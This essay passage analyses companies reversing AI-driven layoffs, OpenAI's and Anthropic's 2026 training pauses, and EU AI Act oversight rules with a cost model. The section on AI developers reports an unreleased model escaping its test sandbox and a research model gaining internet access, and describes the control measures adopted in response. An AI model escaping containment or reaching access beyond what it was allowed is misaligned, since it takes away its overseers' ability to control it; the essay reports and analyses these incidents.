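
Klarna is the best-known example of a company that cut back on human staff and then changed course. In December 2023, it stopped hiring anyone except engineers. The next year, it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents, and shares of Teleperformance, a call-centre company, fell sharply, The Star reports. Investors evidently took the announcement as bad news for businesses that sell human labour.

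In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company was recruiting people again. He said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. None of the reports mentions pressure from a union or regulator. Siemiatkowski had an interest in presenting the change as a commitment to customers, but he also admitted a mistake, which makes his explanation more believable.

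The reversal was only partial. EMARKETER reports that Klarna still used a few thousand outsourced agents when it announced the new plan, and intended to replace them with the recruits. A month later, Siemiatkowski described human service as an offer for VIPs and defended the company's use of AI (Davis, 2025, *Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service*). In November 2025, Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the reversal.

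Klarna's shares did not trade publicly in May, so there was no daily price to show how investors reacted. When it listed in New York in September 2025, investors valued it at about $15 billion, close to the target that The Star had reported in May, and the shares rose about 15% on the first day. Hiring people again didn't prevent a successful listing. But four months had passed, and the valuation reflected Klarna's growth, its lending and market sentiment, so we can infer little from it about what investors thought of human customer service.

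In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a new AI voice system had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. After the union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, the bank withdrew the cuts in August, apologised, and accepted that it still needed the jobs.

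The union was able to make the bank reconsider because the system wasn't handling enough of the work. If call volumes had really fallen, the same complaint would probably have achieved less. Investors had little reason to react, because if each job cost A$100,000 a year, the cuts would have saved A$4.5 million, or about 0.05% of the bank's annual profit of roughly A$10 billion.

Surveys suggest that such reversals are fairly common. TechSpot reports that 29% of companies surveyed by the recruitment firm Robert Half, and 44% of those in finance, had rehired people for exactly the jobs they had eliminated. About 40% of hiring managers said AI could not replace their staff's knowledge of the organisation, and 35% were disappointed by the productivity gains. Robert Half earns money when companies hire, so it benefits when employers believe AI layoffs are a mistake.

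The research firm Forrester predicted that companies would quietly reverse about half of the layoffs they attributed to AI, often by hiring cheaper workers abroad. Gartner, another research firm, similarly predicted that half of the businesses that had cut customer-service jobs because of AI would refill them under new job titles by 2027. But only 20% of the 321 customer-service leaders in Gartner's accompanying survey had reduced their staff at all. If half of that group rehired, that would be about 32 of the 321.

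Companies that rehired people seem to have done so mostly because the AI worked less well than they expected. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, cites an IBM survey in which only one in four AI projects delivered the promised return. Rehiring for this reason is a kind of market discipline, since poor service loses customers. But that discipline works best for errors that customers notice quickly. A customer who gets a useless answer will complain the same day, while a loan that nobody checked may take years to default. Better AI would also remove this reason to rehire, and AI has improved a great deal since Klarna changed course.

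### AI developers that accepted delays

The two largest specialist AI developers slowed their own work in 2026, although both depend on investors to pay for it. OpenAI slowed first. According to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), it paused some of its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment where the company tests it. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) adds that the company was rewriting its main safety document, most of which dated from 2023. Anthropic said at the time that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause.

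OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes what the company changed. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass one review before OpenAI's staff can use it and another before release.

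These are operating checks on the models themselves. At the rate Knight Capital lost money in 2012, it would have lost about $6 million in 35 seconds, instead of the $460 million it did lose. A person or another system would still have had to notice the problem and give the order.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced its own delay, putting off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the explanation by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who says no incident prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. *Anthropic's next model slips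 to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 staff to safety work.

Anthropic made the announcement five weeks after publishing the prospectus for its share sale. Its managers evidently thought they could admit to a costly delay and still attract investors. We can't measure well whether they were right, because Anthropic did not yet have the trading history that an event study needs. An event study of OpenAI's pause isn't possible either, because OpenAI had no publicly traded shares at the time.

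In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that markets could reward this kind of caution through a "Race to the Top", in which one company's safety practices attract employees and sometimes customers, so its competitors copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which practice persuaded them to join Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. This mechanism works through the labour market and doesn't require shareholders to care about safety. However, Amodei runs Anthropic, which benefits from this account, and he gives no figures for how many competitors changed their practices.

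In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the effect exists but thinks even the best practices are badly inadequate. A leading company also encourages its competitors to develop AI faster, so they may copy its speed along with its caution. Mowshowitz adds that a job candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to exaggerate how much a safety practice mattered to them.

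The pauses count against the strongest form of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, since two companies in a close race gave up time for safety and kept operating. But OpenAI's pauses followed failures it could hardly ignore, the longest confirmed delay is a matter of weeks, and neither company stopped development. Amodei writes that commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom is "very real", and he asks the US Congress for a legal speed limit, which a company would need less if it expected the market to reward caution enough.

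### What a legal minimum changes

A law can protect a careful company from cheaper competitors by making them pay for human oversight too. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires such oversight for "high-risk" systems, such as those that judge whether a person should get a loan. The requirement would not normally cover an online shop's refunds. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay fits what Kulveit and colleagues predicted, that regulation will lag behind the technology.

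Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, override its output and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and how people use it. The article generally requires at least two people to confirm each result before anyone acts on it, but only for systems that identify people by their bodies, as with face recognition.

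A lender can therefore comply without having a person approve every loan. AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, says in a non-binding guide that human involvement in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. It adds that companies need more demanding checks and governance where people can exercise less oversight. A company could follow this guidance by using automated limits that work better than a tired employee, but it could also cite the guidance to argue that very little human review is enough.

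Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, so a company may find it cheapest to employ reviewers who satisfy an inspector but catch few errors. A lender with €500 million in yearly revenue would face a maximum fine of €15 million for breaching these duties. Suppose a regulator has a 60% chance each year of fining the lender if it has no reviewers, which is easy to spot, and a 5% chance if its reviewers approve everything.

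| | Wages | Lender's own losses from errors | Expected fine | Total without the law | Total with the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewers | €0 | €6 million | €9 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| Reviewers in name only | €1 million | €6 million | €0.75 million | €7 million | €7.75 million |
| Effective reviewers | €8 million | €2 million | €0 | €10 million | €10 million |

Without the law, the lender would save money by employing no reviewers. The law makes it hire a few, but they catch nothing, so borrowers are no safer. Effective review becomes the cheapest choice only if the regulator has more than a 20% chance of catching and fining a lender with ineffective reviewers. To reach that level, inspectors would have to test the reviewers, for example by planting errors in their work, instead of checking that the lender employs them. Otherwise, a lender with good reviewers remains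 exposed to a competitor that saves €7 million by hiring people who approve everything.

Liability for harm can also help, because it makes a careless company pay for more of the losses it causes. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants to keep this liability alongside new rules. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but says it is not enough on its own. It is weakest for companies that could not pay for their worst disaster, such as the refund shop.

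Customers can set a minimum level of human review by contract without waiting for a regulator. A business that uses Birch to pay its invoices might require a named accountant to approve every payment above $50,000, and reserve the right to inspect the records. Alder would have to hire accountants to compete for that customer, so its lower wage bill would no longer be an advantage. The customer also has a better reason than most regulators to check that the accountant reads the invoices, because its own money is at stake. But some customers may want a signature mainly to have somebody to blame, and they would accept an accountant who approves everything.
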